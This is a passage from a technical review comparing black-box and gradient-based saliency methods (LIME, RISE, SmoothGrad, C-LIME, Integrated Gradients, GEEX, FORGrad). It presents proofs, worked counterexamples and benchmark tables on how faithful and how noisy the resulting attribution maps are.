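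Garreau and Mardaoui quantify the same effect in LIME. They study a simple detector that fires only if every pixel of a shape is lit. If the shape extends over $q$ superpixels, each receives a coefficient of about $1/2^{q-1}$, so a shape spread over five superpixels scores about 1/16 in each, compared with 1 for a shape inside a single superpixel. The random offsets in RISE reduce the problem by moving the borders from mask to mask, whereas LIME's superpixels stay fixed for the whole run.

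Saliency misattribution happens when an irrelevant area is visible alongside a relevant one and is credited with part of the high output. Sakowicz demonstrates this with a picture divided into three cells, one with a dog, one with a cat and one empty. As the share of visible cells rose to 90%, the empty cell's score approached the dog cell's. The cat cell's score was less affected, because the class probabilities must add up to one and a visible cat lowers the probability of "dog".

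Sakowicz says that misattribution fades as the number of masks grows, but this holds only for misattribution caused by chance pairings. In the three-feature example, the sky still scores 0.75 when RISE uses all eight masks. Its score is $1 - (1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability that a mask keeps a given feature, which gives 0.36 at $p = 0.2$ and 0.99 at $p = 0.9$. The gazelles score 1 at either value, so at $p = 0.9$ the gap is just 0.01 and sampling error easily hides it.

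Keeping very little of the image visible also causes problems. On a grid of 16 cells with 12.5% visible, more than one mask in ten is completely dark and gives RISE no information. Sakowicz recommends keeping 20 to 50% visible, though much of the evidence comes from testing settings on only two photographs. The right share also depends on the kind of input. When Fel and colleagues applied Sobol indices to film reviews, masks that removed half the words did worse than Occlusion, which removes one word at a time, because they often deleted the few words that conveyed the verdict. When the masks removed about 5% of the words, the method did as well as Occlusion.

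## Do the two families measure different things?

A gradient measures the effect of a perturbation, relative to its size, as that size shrinks to zero. For this reason, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) call the two families closely related in *Interpreto*, which describes a software library with methods from both. Several theorems make the relation more precise. In one case, a gradient-based method and a black-box method have exactly the same expected scores, while in others the match is approximate and depends on the model.

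### A fitted slope is an averaged gradient

Where SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an input, a black-box user could query the model on the same copies and fit a linear function to the outputs by least squares. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, call this second procedure C-LIME, for continuous LIME, and prove that both have the same expected result:

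$$\text{SmoothGrad}(x) = \text{C-LIME}(x) = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}\big(a, f(a)\big), \qquad a \sim \mathcal{N}(x, \Sigma).$$

Here $a$ is a noisy copy of the input $x$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise. Each entry of the covariance on the right measures how the output varies with one feature across the noisy copies.

The C-LIME half of the proof uses ordinary regression. The fit minimises the mean of $(f(a) - b - w \cdot a)^2$. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b = \mathbb{E}[f(a)] - w \cdot x$, and substituting this into the corresponding condition for $w$ gives $\Sigma w = \mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$.

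The SmoothGrad half uses Stein's lemma, a property of the normal distribution:

$$\mathrm{cov}\big(a, f(a)\big) = \Sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(a)].$$

With one feature and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the lemma takes two steps. The normal density $p$ satisfies $p'(a) = -(a - x)\,p(a)/\sigma^2$, so

$$\int (a - x) f(a)\, p(a)\, da = -\sigma^2 \int f(a)\, p'(a)\, da = \sigma^2 \int f'(a)\, p(a)\, da.$$

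The last step is integration by parts, in which the boundary terms vanish because the bell curve falls to zero faster than $f$ grows. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives the average gradient.

Agarwal and colleagues assume only that the derivative exists almost everywhere and has a finite mean. This assumption is not quite enough, because the integration by parts fails if $f$ jumps. For example, a model might return 0 below a threshold and 1 above it. For an input exactly at the threshold, the gradient is zero at every noisy copy, so SmoothGrad returns 0. But the fitted line has slope $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about $0.4/\sigma$, because the copies below the threshold give 0 and those above it give 1. The theorem therefore covers ordinary neural networks, whose outputs are continuous, but not decision trees, where only the black-box method detects the jump.

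C-LIME also differs from the LIME that most people run. It adds Gaussian noise to the feature values instead of switching features on and off. It gives all perturbed copies equal weight, since the noise already concentrates them near the input. It has no penalty or feature selection to keep the explanation short, and it skips the step in which LIME for tables sorts continuous values into bins. Restoring a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the squared coefficients does little harm, because if every feature has noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the penalty multiplies all the scores by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \lambda)$ and preserves their ranking. The change from on-off masks to noise matters much more, since it means the theorem doesn't apply to image LIME with superpixels.

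Where the theorem applies, C-LIME must return the same nearly empty map as SmoothGrad in the example of the two gazelles, even though it doesn't use gradients. The methods also share good properties, such as stability. Agarwal and colleagues bound how quickly either map can change as the input changes, and the bound tightens in proportion to the width of the noise.

### What the missing gradients cost

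Equal expected values don't mean equal effort. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error a user will tolerate, $\delta$ the accepted chance of exceeding it, $d$ the number of features and $G$ the largest gradient of the model. For SmoothGrad, Agarwal and colleagues prove that it is enough to draw

$$n \ge C\left(\frac{G}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 \ln\frac{d}{\delta}$$

noisy copies, where $C$ is a constant. For C-LIME, with outputs between −1 and 1, their bound is

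$$n \ge C\,\frac{d\,\ln(d/\delta)}{\min\big(\varepsilon\sigma^2,\; \varepsilon\sigma^3/\lVert x\rVert,\; \lVert x\rVert,\; 1/\sigma^2\big)^2}.$$

The formula for the query-only method has an extra factor of $d$, which is 150,528 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image. Both formulas give upper bounds on what a user needs, so their ratio doesn't measure how much more the query-only method needs in practice.

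We might still expect a gap of this kind, because one backward pass returns $d$ numbers while one query returns only one. A linear function of $d$ features has $d + 1$ unknowns, counting the intercept, so fitting one without a penalty to a 224×224 RGB image takes at least 150,529 queries to give a unique answer. Superpixels and coarse grids cut $d$ to about 100 or 49, so black-box maps are coarse largely to save queries.

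In the experiments, around 100 copies were enough for the two methods to nearly agree, and SmoothGrad settled faster than C-LIME. Smaller noise also helped both, although the C-LIME bound grows as $\sigma$ shrinks, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to their worst-case analysis. But the models were small networks with ten units per hidden layer. The inputs were tables of company accounts and shopping sessions with at most 15 features, plus a simulated data set with two. These results aren't much evidence about photographs, where $d$ is ten thousand times larger.

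### Superpixel LIME and Integrated Gradients

For masks, the closest gradient-based relative is Integrated Gradients. Garreau and Mardaoui begin with a linear model $f(x) = \sum_u \lambda_u x_u$, where $u$ runs over the pixels. With many masks and no penalty, the LIME score of a superpixel $J_j$ approaches

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u\,(x_u - x'_u),$$

where $x'$ is the picture with every superpixel replaced by its fill colour. Unlike the scores in the gazelle example, this result is the same for any setting of LIME's distance weights. Integrated Gradients with baseline $x'$ gives each pixel exactly $\lambda_u (x_u - x'_u)$, so adding up its scores within a superpixel reproduces LIME.

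To extend this to a deep network, Garreau and Mardaoui approximate the network by a linear function whose slopes come from the average gradient along the straight line between $x'$ and $x$. The formula above then becomes the sum of Integrated Gradients over the superpixel. They don't bound the error of this approximation, but they test it by comparing the top five superpixels from each method on 1,000 pictures per model. They divide the number of superpixels on both lists by the number on either, so three shared superpixels out of five score 0.43. A random choice would score about 0.05.

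| Model | Pictures | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Network with one hidden layer | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.99 |
| 12-layer network | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet photographs | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet photographs | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet photographs | 0.35 |

The near-perfect match occurred on a network that classified only 35% of its pictures correctly. For the networks people would want to explain, the two methods share two or three of the top five superpixels, and their scores still differ considerably. The link also holds only if both methods use the same baseline and the model is fairly smooth. On a random forest, Integrated Gradients are zero everywhere, but LIME's scores can be nonzero.

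The methods give different answers because they query different inputs. Integrated Gradients uses inputs along one line, on which all features fade together. Masking methods use combinations in which some features are fully present and others fully absent. When a function returns the smaller of 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the 1, because it remains the smaller number all along the line from zero. The four masks give outputs of 1, 0, 0 and 0, so LIME with equal weights gives each number $2 \times (0.5 - 0.25) = 0.5$, and more queries would not remove the disagreement.

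### One scheme for eight methods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, put these comparisons into a common form. Each method picks a simple function $g$ that stays close to the model $f$ over some set of altered inputs:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x, \xi).$$

The neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}$ determines how random changes $\xi$ alter the input $x$, and the loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$. In all eight methods $g$ is linear, and its weights are the saliency scores. Black-box methods use a loss that compares the outputs of $f$ and $g$. Gradient-based methods fit the same form if the loss is instead the squared distance between their gradients. A linear function has the same gradient $w$ everywhere, and the $w$ with the smallest mean squared distance to a set of gradients is their average.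 When $\xi$ is Gaussian noise added to $x$, that average is SmoothGrad.

| Method | How it alters the input | What the linear function must match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Adds noise whose width goes to zero | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Adds Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| C-LIME | Adds Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | Scales the whole input by a factor near 1 | Gradients |
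| Integrated Gradients | Scales the whole input by a factor between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Occlusion | Removes one feature at a time | Outputs |
| LIME | Random masks with LIME's distance weights | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random masks with Shapley weights | Outputs |

Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM don't fit the scheme.

Han and colleagues then measured how similar the methods' scores were for neural networks trained on two tables of about 20 features each, one on life expectancy in different countries and the other on home-equity loans. SmoothGrad's scores resembled the plain gradient's, but two other gradient methods, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, gave scores similar to those of the query methods LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion.

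Part of the reason is that the two groups measure different things. On a linear model, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weight $w_i$, which is how sensitive the output is to feature $i$. The other five return $w_i x_i$, which is how much the feature contributes compared with a baseline of zero. A dark pixel with a large weight scores high in the first group and near zero in the second. Han and colleagues criticize the second group for failing to recover the weights, and recommend the first group for continuous data. That is reasonable if the user wants to know the sensitivity, but someone who asks why the model labeled this photograph a gazelle probably wants the contributions.

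They also prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. However well an explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its worst error is at least as large as the distance between the model and the nearest linear function. They prove this by finding an input where the explanation fails and building the second neighbourhood around it. The theorem rules out a universally best method, but it doesn't imply that all methods are equally good in practice, because the second neighbourhood may lie among inputs that no user cares about.

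In an accompanying experiment, Han and colleagues changed the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the output moved. LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when they replaced the features with zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when they added Gaussian noise. A benchmark that deletes pixels therefore favors methods that compute their scores by deleting or fading pixels, whichever family they come from.

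### Estimating gradients from queries

The formula $\Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$ contains only inputs and outputs, so it can serve as a gradient estimator for someone who has no access to gradients. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, reach nearly the same estimator through the likelihood-ratio method, a technique from stochastic optimisation. With Gaussian noise $z_i$ of variance $\sigma^2$ on every pixel, it is

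$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{n\sigma^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x + z_i)\, z_i.$$

The method multiplies each noise pattern by the output it produced and sums the results, so patterns that raise the class score count for more. Zhang and colleagues prove, again with integration by parts, that the estimator's expected value is the average gradient over the noisy copies. SmoothGrad and C-LIME have the same expected value. The estimate can replace the true gradient in any gradient-based method, including Integrated Gradients.

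On photographs the estimate is poor. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the gradient from backpropagation using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.11 after 10,000 queries and 0.21 after 100,000. Much of the error comes from the number of pixels. Even for a linear model, and after subtracting the output on the original picture, the expected similarity is about $1/\sqrt{1 + d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of input values and $n$ is the number of queries. For a 224 × 224 colour image and 10,000 queries, this is 0.25.

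To reduce the error, they add noise only inside a random rectangle. Similarity rose to 0.39 with rectangles a tenth of the picture's size, compared with 0.15 for rectangles half its size. Their proof that rectangles reduce the variance assumes that each pixel receives noise as often with rectangles as without. If a rectangle covers a tenth of the pixels, meeting that condition takes ten times as many queries.

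The maps nevertheless did well in tests. Zhang and colleagues ran four gradient-based methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using both true and estimated gradients. They compared the results on the deletion test and the insertion test, which adds the top-scored pixels first to an empty picture and gives a better score when the output rises faster. The estimated version scored slightly better in every combination of method, model and test. For Integrated Gradients on ResNet-18, the deletion score fell from 11.9 to 10.3 and the insertion score rose from 62.2 to 64.8.

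The similarity is too low for the better scores to come from recovering the true gradient. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to the smoothing effect of the noise, which is plausible because the noise changes the neighbourhood. The tests can therefore score a rough estimate of the gradient higher than the gradient itself, which is a reason to be cautious about them.

The same group applied the method to GPT-Vision, a model that answers questions about pictures in text. The estimator needs a number, so they scored each answer by its similarity to the correct one, using the internal representations of an open model. When GPT-Vision misjudged which of two cars was slower, the map highlighted mainly the left car, and they concluded that the model could not understand speed from the image. The map doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because it shows which pixels affect the similarity score,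 and that score also depends on the open model.

### From an estimated gradient to an estimated path

Estimated gradients saturate just as true ones do. GEEX, short for gradient-estimation-based explanation, deals with this by estimating Integrated Gradients directly. Cai and Wunder (2024), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, draw a random point on the line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ for every query and add noise there. With Gaussian noise, the scores are

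$$\phi = \frac{x - x'}{n} \circ \sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(x' + \alpha_i (x - x') + \epsilon_i\big)\,\frac{\epsilon_i}{\sigma^2},$$

where each $\alpha_i$ is uniform between 0 and 1, $\epsilon_i$ is noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $\circ$ multiplies feature by feature. Spreading the queries along the whole line works better than estimating a full gradient at each of a few points, because neighbouring points have similar gradients and their queries reinforce each other.

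Cai and Wunder set out to prove that GEEX keeps the main guarantees of Integrated Gradients as the number of queries grows. A feature with no effect on the model gets a score of zero. If the input $x$ and baseline $x'$ differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. Models that compute the same function get the same map, and the map of a sum of models is the sum of their maps. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

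However, the completeness proof drops higher-order terms that don't vanish when the noise has a fixed width. The scores instead add up to the difference in output for the smoothed model $f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x + \epsilon)]$. For $f(x) = x^3$, with input 1 and baseline 0, the true difference is 1, but the GEEX scores sum to $1 + 3\sigma^2$ in the limit. This sum is 1.27 at $\sigma = 0.3$, the width that Cai and Wunder use for ImageNet. The guarantee that a feature gets a nonzero score if it changes the output has the same limitation, because its proof relies on completeness.

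For photographs, Cai and Wunder also blur the noise so that neighbouring pixels change together. By Stein's lemma, the estimate then approaches a blurred version of the averaged gradient. The estimate becomes less noisy but less sharp, which they present as trading correctness for usefulness.

Their tests gave each black-box method 5,000 queries. They scored the maps with a version of the deletion test that averages the proportional fall in the class score, so higher is better here. They replaced deleted pixels with either the baseline (black for handwritten digits, a blurred copy for photographs) or random Gaussian values.

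| Method | Needs gradients | Digits, black | Photographs, blurred | Photographs, random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Yes | 0.884 | 0.378 | 0.856 |
| Estimated gradient | No | 0.883 | 0.381 | 0.729 |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | 0.943 | 0.881 | 0.916 |
| GEEX | No | 0.947 | 0.795 | 0.906 |
| RISE | No | 0.910 | 0.766 | 0.870 |
| LIME | No | 0.865 | 0.693 | 0.884 |
| Pixels in random order | No | 0.309 | 0.400 | 0.743 |

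SmoothGrad and the estimated gradient have almost identical scores in the first two columns, as the theory predicts. On photographs with blurred replacement, both do slightly worse than a random order. GEEX does better than every other black-box method in the table. It does slightly better than Integrated Gradients on the digits and worse on photographs, although Cai and Wunder show that the gap narrows as they add queries. Switching the replacement from blur to random values more than doubles SmoothGrad's score, even though the maps stay the same. This is consistent with Han and colleagues' finding that the choice of test determines much of the ranking.

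### A line with a ripple

A function of one variable shows how strongly the neighbourhood matters when the model has fine detail. Let

$$f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x).$$

On a graph this looks like a straight line with slope 1, since the ripple never moves it by more than 0.01. The gradient is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which swings between −9 and 11 and changes sign several hundred times as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. The expected slope from Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$ is

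$$1 + 10\, e^{-(1000\sigma)^2/2} \cos(1000x).$$

SmoothGrad, C-LIME and the likelihood-ratio estimator all have this expected value.

| Width of the noise | Lowest slope | Highest slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | −9 | 11 |
| 0.0001 | −8.95 | 10.95 |
| 0.001 | −5.07 | 7.07 |
| 0.003 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One full wave of the ripple is about 0.006 long. Noise of width 0.01 covers several waves and averages them out, while noise of width 0.0001 stays on one side of a single wave, so the swings return. With either black-box or white-box access, the smaller width produces a map as erratic as the gradient map, and the larger width gives the correct slope.

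With few samples, querying outputs can give a more accurate slope than averaging gradients. At width 0.01, individual gradients still vary so much that an average of 50 has a standard error of about 1. The slope of a line fitted to 50 outputs has a standard error of only 0.1, because the ripple barely affects the outputs. With thousands of features, though, this advantage soon disappears because the fit must estimate so many slopes at once.

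In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about the same problem. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on a random sample of inputs, beyond what the prediction for the explained input already reveals. For linear functions the gradient is informative, because the gradient and one output together determine the whole function. If the functions can also have tiny wiggles of any shape, the gradient is completely uninformative, because one can always bend the function in a minute region around the input to produce any gradient without changing the predictions on the sample.

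Wide noise limits how much such a wiggle can change the estimated slope. A wiggle that never exceeds a height $h$ can shift the slope estimated with Gaussian noise by at most about $0.8\,h/\sigma$, whatever its shape. The theorem is also a worst-case result about a whole class of functions, and a trained network may be much better behaved. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative again if their size and rate of change are both limited.

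For these functions, the error depends on the size of the neighbourhood, and the choice between gradients and queries mainly affects the amount of computation. If larger neighbourhoods always reduced the error, large masks would give the most reliable maps. In the ripple example, replacing $x = 1$ with a baseline of 0 gives a score of 1.008, which has almost no error.

But a mask moves features only towards the baseline, whereas wide Gaussian noise moves them both ways. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 1$, the noise-based slope is 2 at every width, while removing the feature by setting $x$ to 0 gives a score of 1. A mask also skips the values between the original input and the baseline. Han and colleagues give the example of $\sin(wx)$ where $wx$ is a multiple of $\pi$. The output is zero whether the feature is present or absent, so every method based on on/off masks gives it a score of zero, however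 much the function oscillates in between.

Shapley values can be uninformative even though they consider many combinations of features. Günther and colleagues prove this for decision trees of unlimited depth, when values drawn from the data replace the missing features. The Shapley values depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input, so deep enough trees can have the same Shapley values but make different predictions for other inputs. Limiting the depth makes the Shapley values informative.

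These theorems therefore leave open how far the rule holds for large masks on photographs. That depends on how a network behaves on pictures with half their content missing, which none of the proofs covers.

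## Do black-box maps avoid the noise of gradients?

A plain gradient map of a photograph is typically a speckle of bright and dark pixels, while a RISE map shows a few soft patches. The patches are easier to read, but they are more accurate only if the speckle is an error. The speckle may instead correctly show how the network responds to very small changes in the input.

### Where the speckle comes from

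A ReLU unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network is a linear function of the picture and its gradient stays constant. When a small change to the picture switches a unit, the gradient jumps, even though the output barely changes. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) also links the erratic gradients of deep networks to ReLU units in particular.

Downsampling adds a second kind of noise, which varies from pixel to pixel within one picture. A max-pooling layer shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each block, usually 2 by 2. On the backward pass, the position that held the largest value gets the whole signal and the other three get nothing, whereas average pooling would give each position a quarter of the signal.

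Striding, where a filter moves more than one position at a time, has a similar effect. A filter three values wide that moves in steps of two covers every second position twice and the ones in between once. If its weights are all equal, the gradient alternates 2, 1, 2, 1 even when the picture has no such pattern.

The gradient is still correct, because for a small enough change, only the pixel that max pooling selected affects the output. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) add in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that ReLU networks sometimes do rely on individual pixels. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* leaves open whether the noise reflects real features of the network or comes from the attribution method.

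### The Fourier study

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured the speckle using a Fourier transform, which writes a map as a sum of waves. Low frequencies describe broad patches, and high frequencies describe changes from one pixel to the next. For each attribution method, the researchers averaged the waves' strength at each frequency over 1,000 photographs and all directions, then fitted a line to measure how fast it falls as frequency rises.

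On a ResNet50, the white-box maps had more high-frequency power than the black-box maps, with Grad-CAM in between. The gradient itself had the same excess. Its high-frequency power jumped at each max-pooling layer during the backward pass and stayed roughly level between them. An untrained network had nearly the same profile, so the pattern comes from the architecture rather than training. A version with average pooling had much less of this excess, and Muzellec and colleagues suspect that the remainder comes from striding. In a VGG16, max-pooling with a stride of 1 added less high-frequency power than with a stride of 2, but increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made no difference.

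They then tested whether the high frequencies carry information. For a small change $\varepsilon$, the gradient predicts the new output:

$$f(x + \varepsilon) \approx f(x) + \varepsilon \cdot \nabla f(x).$$

Removing the high frequencies from $\nabla f$ barely increased the prediction error, while replacing the gradient with zeros, shuffled values or random noise increased it much more. Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the high frequencies can count as noise.

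The test supports only the conclusion that the discarded part of the gradient matters little for the changes tested. Let the gradient be $l + h$, where $l$ is the smooth part and $h$ is the fine part that the filter removes. Because waves of different frequency are orthogonal, changing the input by $th$ for small $t$ changes the output by about $t \lVert h \rVert^2$, while the filtered gradient predicts no change. Someone looking for tiny changes that fool the network therefore needs $h$.

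### Insertion, deletion and faithfulness

To compare the maps, Muzellec and colleagues used the insertion and deletion scores that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced with RISE. Insertion adds the top-ranked pixels first, and deletion removes them first. With $T_k$ for the $k$ top-ranked of $n$ pixels, the scores are the average outputs along the way:

$$I = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(x_{T_k}), \qquad D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(x_{\setminus T_k}), \qquad F = I - D.$$

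Here $x_{T_k}$ keeps only the pixels in $T_k$, and $x_{\setminus T_k}$ removes them. These studies call the difference $F$ faithfulness, and it is higher for better maps. However, it captures only one aspect of whether a map matches what the model relies on.

In the example with two gazelles and a patch of sky, ranking both gazelles above the sky gives insertion outputs of 1, 1, 1 and deletion outputs of 1, 0, 0, so $F = 1 - 1/3 = 2/3$. Ranking the sky first gives insertion outputs of 0, 1, 1 and deletion outputs of 1, 1, 0, so $F = 2/3 - 2/3 = 0$. $F$ depends only on the order of the scores, not their size.

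### Filtering the gradient

If high frequencies spoil gradient maps, removing them should help. Muzellec and colleagues propose FORGrad, a filter that removes all frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient before the attribution method uses it. For each combination of network and method, they chose the cut-off that gave the highest $F$ on 1,280 photographs, then tested it on 1,280 others. For gradient times input on ResNet50, a cut-off of 10 cycles per picture worked well, but 5 made the map too diffuse to read.

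The table shows their results for ResNet50. VarGrad maps the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the picture, while SmoothGrad maps the mean. The μFidelity column gives another measure of faithfulness, which becomes relevant later.

| Method | Needs gradients | $F$ | $F$ after filtering | μFidelity | Seconds for 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Yes | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
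| Gradient times input | Yes | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.7 |
| SmoothGrad | Yes | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 47 |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 43 |
| Guided backpropagation | Yes | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 8 |
| VarGrad | Yes | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 42 |
| Grad-CAM | Yes, in the last layers | 0.31 | – | 0.40 | 5 |
| Occlusion | No | 0.20 | – | 0.39 | 368 |
| HSIC | No | 0.33 | – | 0.47 | 456 |
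| Sobol | No | 0.34 | – | 0.47 | 578 |
| RISE | No | 0.41 | – | 0.34 | 626 |

RISE had the highest score, and filtered SmoothGrad came second in less than a tenth of the time. But black-box methods didn't consistently score higher than white-box ones in the table. Occlusion, the simplest black-box method, scored barely better than the plain gradient, and unfiltered VarGrad scored above two black-box methods, Sobol and HSIC.

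VarGrad's result also suggests that the fluctuations are not just noise. As Sarpong and Commey note, VarGrad highlights the features for which the gradient is locally unstable. Since a map of this instability scores so well, the strength of the fluctuations probably indicates something about where the evidence is, even when their individual values are useless.

The filter helped less on other architectures. On ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, it raised the plain gradient's score from −0.01 to 0.06 but lowered that of Integrated Gradients from 0.11 to 0.07. On a Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts the picture into patches and relates them through attention instead of convolution, the plain gradient's score went from 0.09 to 0.10. Transformers have no max-pooling, which fits the explanation. Black-box methods also had only a small advantage on the ViT, where HSIC scored 0.20,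 Integrated Gradients 0.19 and RISE 0.18.

Muzellec and colleagues also ranked the methods by $F$ plus μFidelity minus an instability score. After filtering, gradient methods took at least four of the top five places on ResNet50. That ranking deserves little weight, because the instability score seems to depend on the scale of the maps. For the plain gradient, the score was 0.67 on ResNet50 and 0.00007 on ConvNeXt.

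### Two retests in 2026

Two newer comparisons show that the result for ResNet50 doesn't carry over to every network. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, measured $F$ on 1,000 photographs for four networks:

| Network | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.396 | 0.397 | 0.568 |
| VGG16 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.532 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.158 | 0.332 | 0.253 |
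| ViT | 0.325 | 0.456 | 0.336 |

RISE won clearly on the two older convolutional networks and lost to Integrated Gradients on the other two. Møller and colleagues suspect that smooth, connected masks suit networks such as ResNet50 and VGG16 but not networks that process a picture in patches. They did not test this directly.

Even the reversal depends on how they replaced the removed pixels. The scores above use a blurred picture for insertion and zeros for deletion. When they used the same replacement for both tests on ConvNeXt, RISE beat Integrated Gradients with all three replacements they tried (0.267 to 0.191 with zeros, for example).

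They also found much smaller gains from FORGrad, which raised the plain gradient's score from 0.294 to 0.308 and that of Integrated Gradients from 0.374 to 0.407. They label these as ResNet50 results, but the scores without FORGrad are identical to their averages over all four networks.

The second comparison, by Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, covers 13 methods and eight networks. It includes a direct test of noise in the sense of instability, which slightly changes the picture and measures how much the map changes. Lower is better:

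| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Plain gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 |
| Occlusion | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 1.31 | 1.68 |

RISE had the best average rank over the eight networks. LIME was among the worst, and on ResNet-50 both LIME and Occlusion were less stable than the plain gradient. So avoiding gradients doesn't guarantee a stable map. RISE's maps were also by far the most diffuse in the comparison, and a nearly even map has little detail to change.

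### What the maps cost

In the 2024 tests, a RISE map took 800 times as long as a plain gradient map on the same graphics card. Later measurements differ widely. Møller and colleagues report 12.8 seconds per map for RISE and 0.008 for the plain gradient, a factor of 1,600. Nishankar and colleagues report 0.67 and 0.032 seconds, a factor of 21. In their setup, Occlusion took 11 seconds and Integrated Gradients took 0.48, not much less than RISE.

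The number of masks, the step between patches and how many pictures the hardware processes at once probably explain most of these differences. It is often more useful to compare black-box methods with SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients than with the plain gradient, since few people who want a clean map would use the plain gradient alone. RISE took 13 to 15 times as long as those two methods in a 2024 comparison. Filtering a gradient adds almost no time per map, but someone first has to find the cut-off for each network and method.

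### Smooth by construction

We can't determine from the Fourier study whether black-box maps are smooth because they are right. A RISE map is a weighted sum of its masks, so its Fourier transform is the same weighted sum of the masks' transforms. Each mask is coarse and has gradual borders, so it contains almost no high frequencies, and no choice of weights can add them. Replacing the model's outputs, which set the weights, with random numbers would produce an equally smooth map.

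Sampling error in RISE therefore appears as blotches about the size of a grid cell. A reader can easily mistake these for evidence, whereas the speckle in gradient maps is easier to recognize as noise. Speckle appears again when a black-box method works at the scale of single pixels, as in the gradient estimates of Zhang and colleagues.

Smoothing can also raise $F$ without adding information about the model. Muzellec and colleagues filtered the finished map instead of the gradient. For the plain gradient, this raised $F$ from 0.18 to 0.28, the same improvement as filtering the gradient. Blurring the map closed more than two fifths of the gap to RISE without querying the model again.

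A map doesn't score well on the metric just because it is smooth. A control experiment used the metric to score two kinds of random maps. One was a soft blob at a random position, and the other had the same pixel values scattered over the whole picture.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | $F$ | μFidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random blob | 0.205 | 0.187 | −0.018 | 0.14 |
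| Random scatter | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.041 | 0.31 |
| Plain gradient | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.189 | 0.39 |

A smooth map with no information scores about zero. Blurring probably helps the gradient because neighbouring pixels share some real signal, which averaging brings out.

The deletion column is more troubling because removing randomly scattered pixels lowered the output almost as fast as removing the pixels that the gradient ranked highest. Scattered deletions disrupt the network's prediction wherever they fall. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) found a related effect in maps from a network's last layer. Some had good deletion scores but located the relevant region poorly, apparently because deleting pixels in a grid-like pattern disrupts the prediction by itself.

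### Judging removal by removal

RISE, Sobol and HSIC compute their scores by removing parts of the image, and the deletion and insertion metrics grade those scores the same way. Muzellec and colleagues acknowledge that black-box methods may do better because their objectives match the metrics, whereas the gradient comes from a network trained to classify. Han and colleagues found the same pattern in tabular data.

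FORGrad has the same problem more directly, since it chooses the cut-off that maximises $F$. Testing on separate photographs rules out a cut-off that only fits the pictures used to choose it, but doesn't show that the filtered map is better by any standard other than $F$.

The μFidelity column offers such a standard, at least in part. This metric removes random sets of pixels $S$ and correlates the drop in the output with the total score of the removed pixels:

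$$\mu F = \mathrm{corr}_S\Big(f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S}),\; \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\Big).$$

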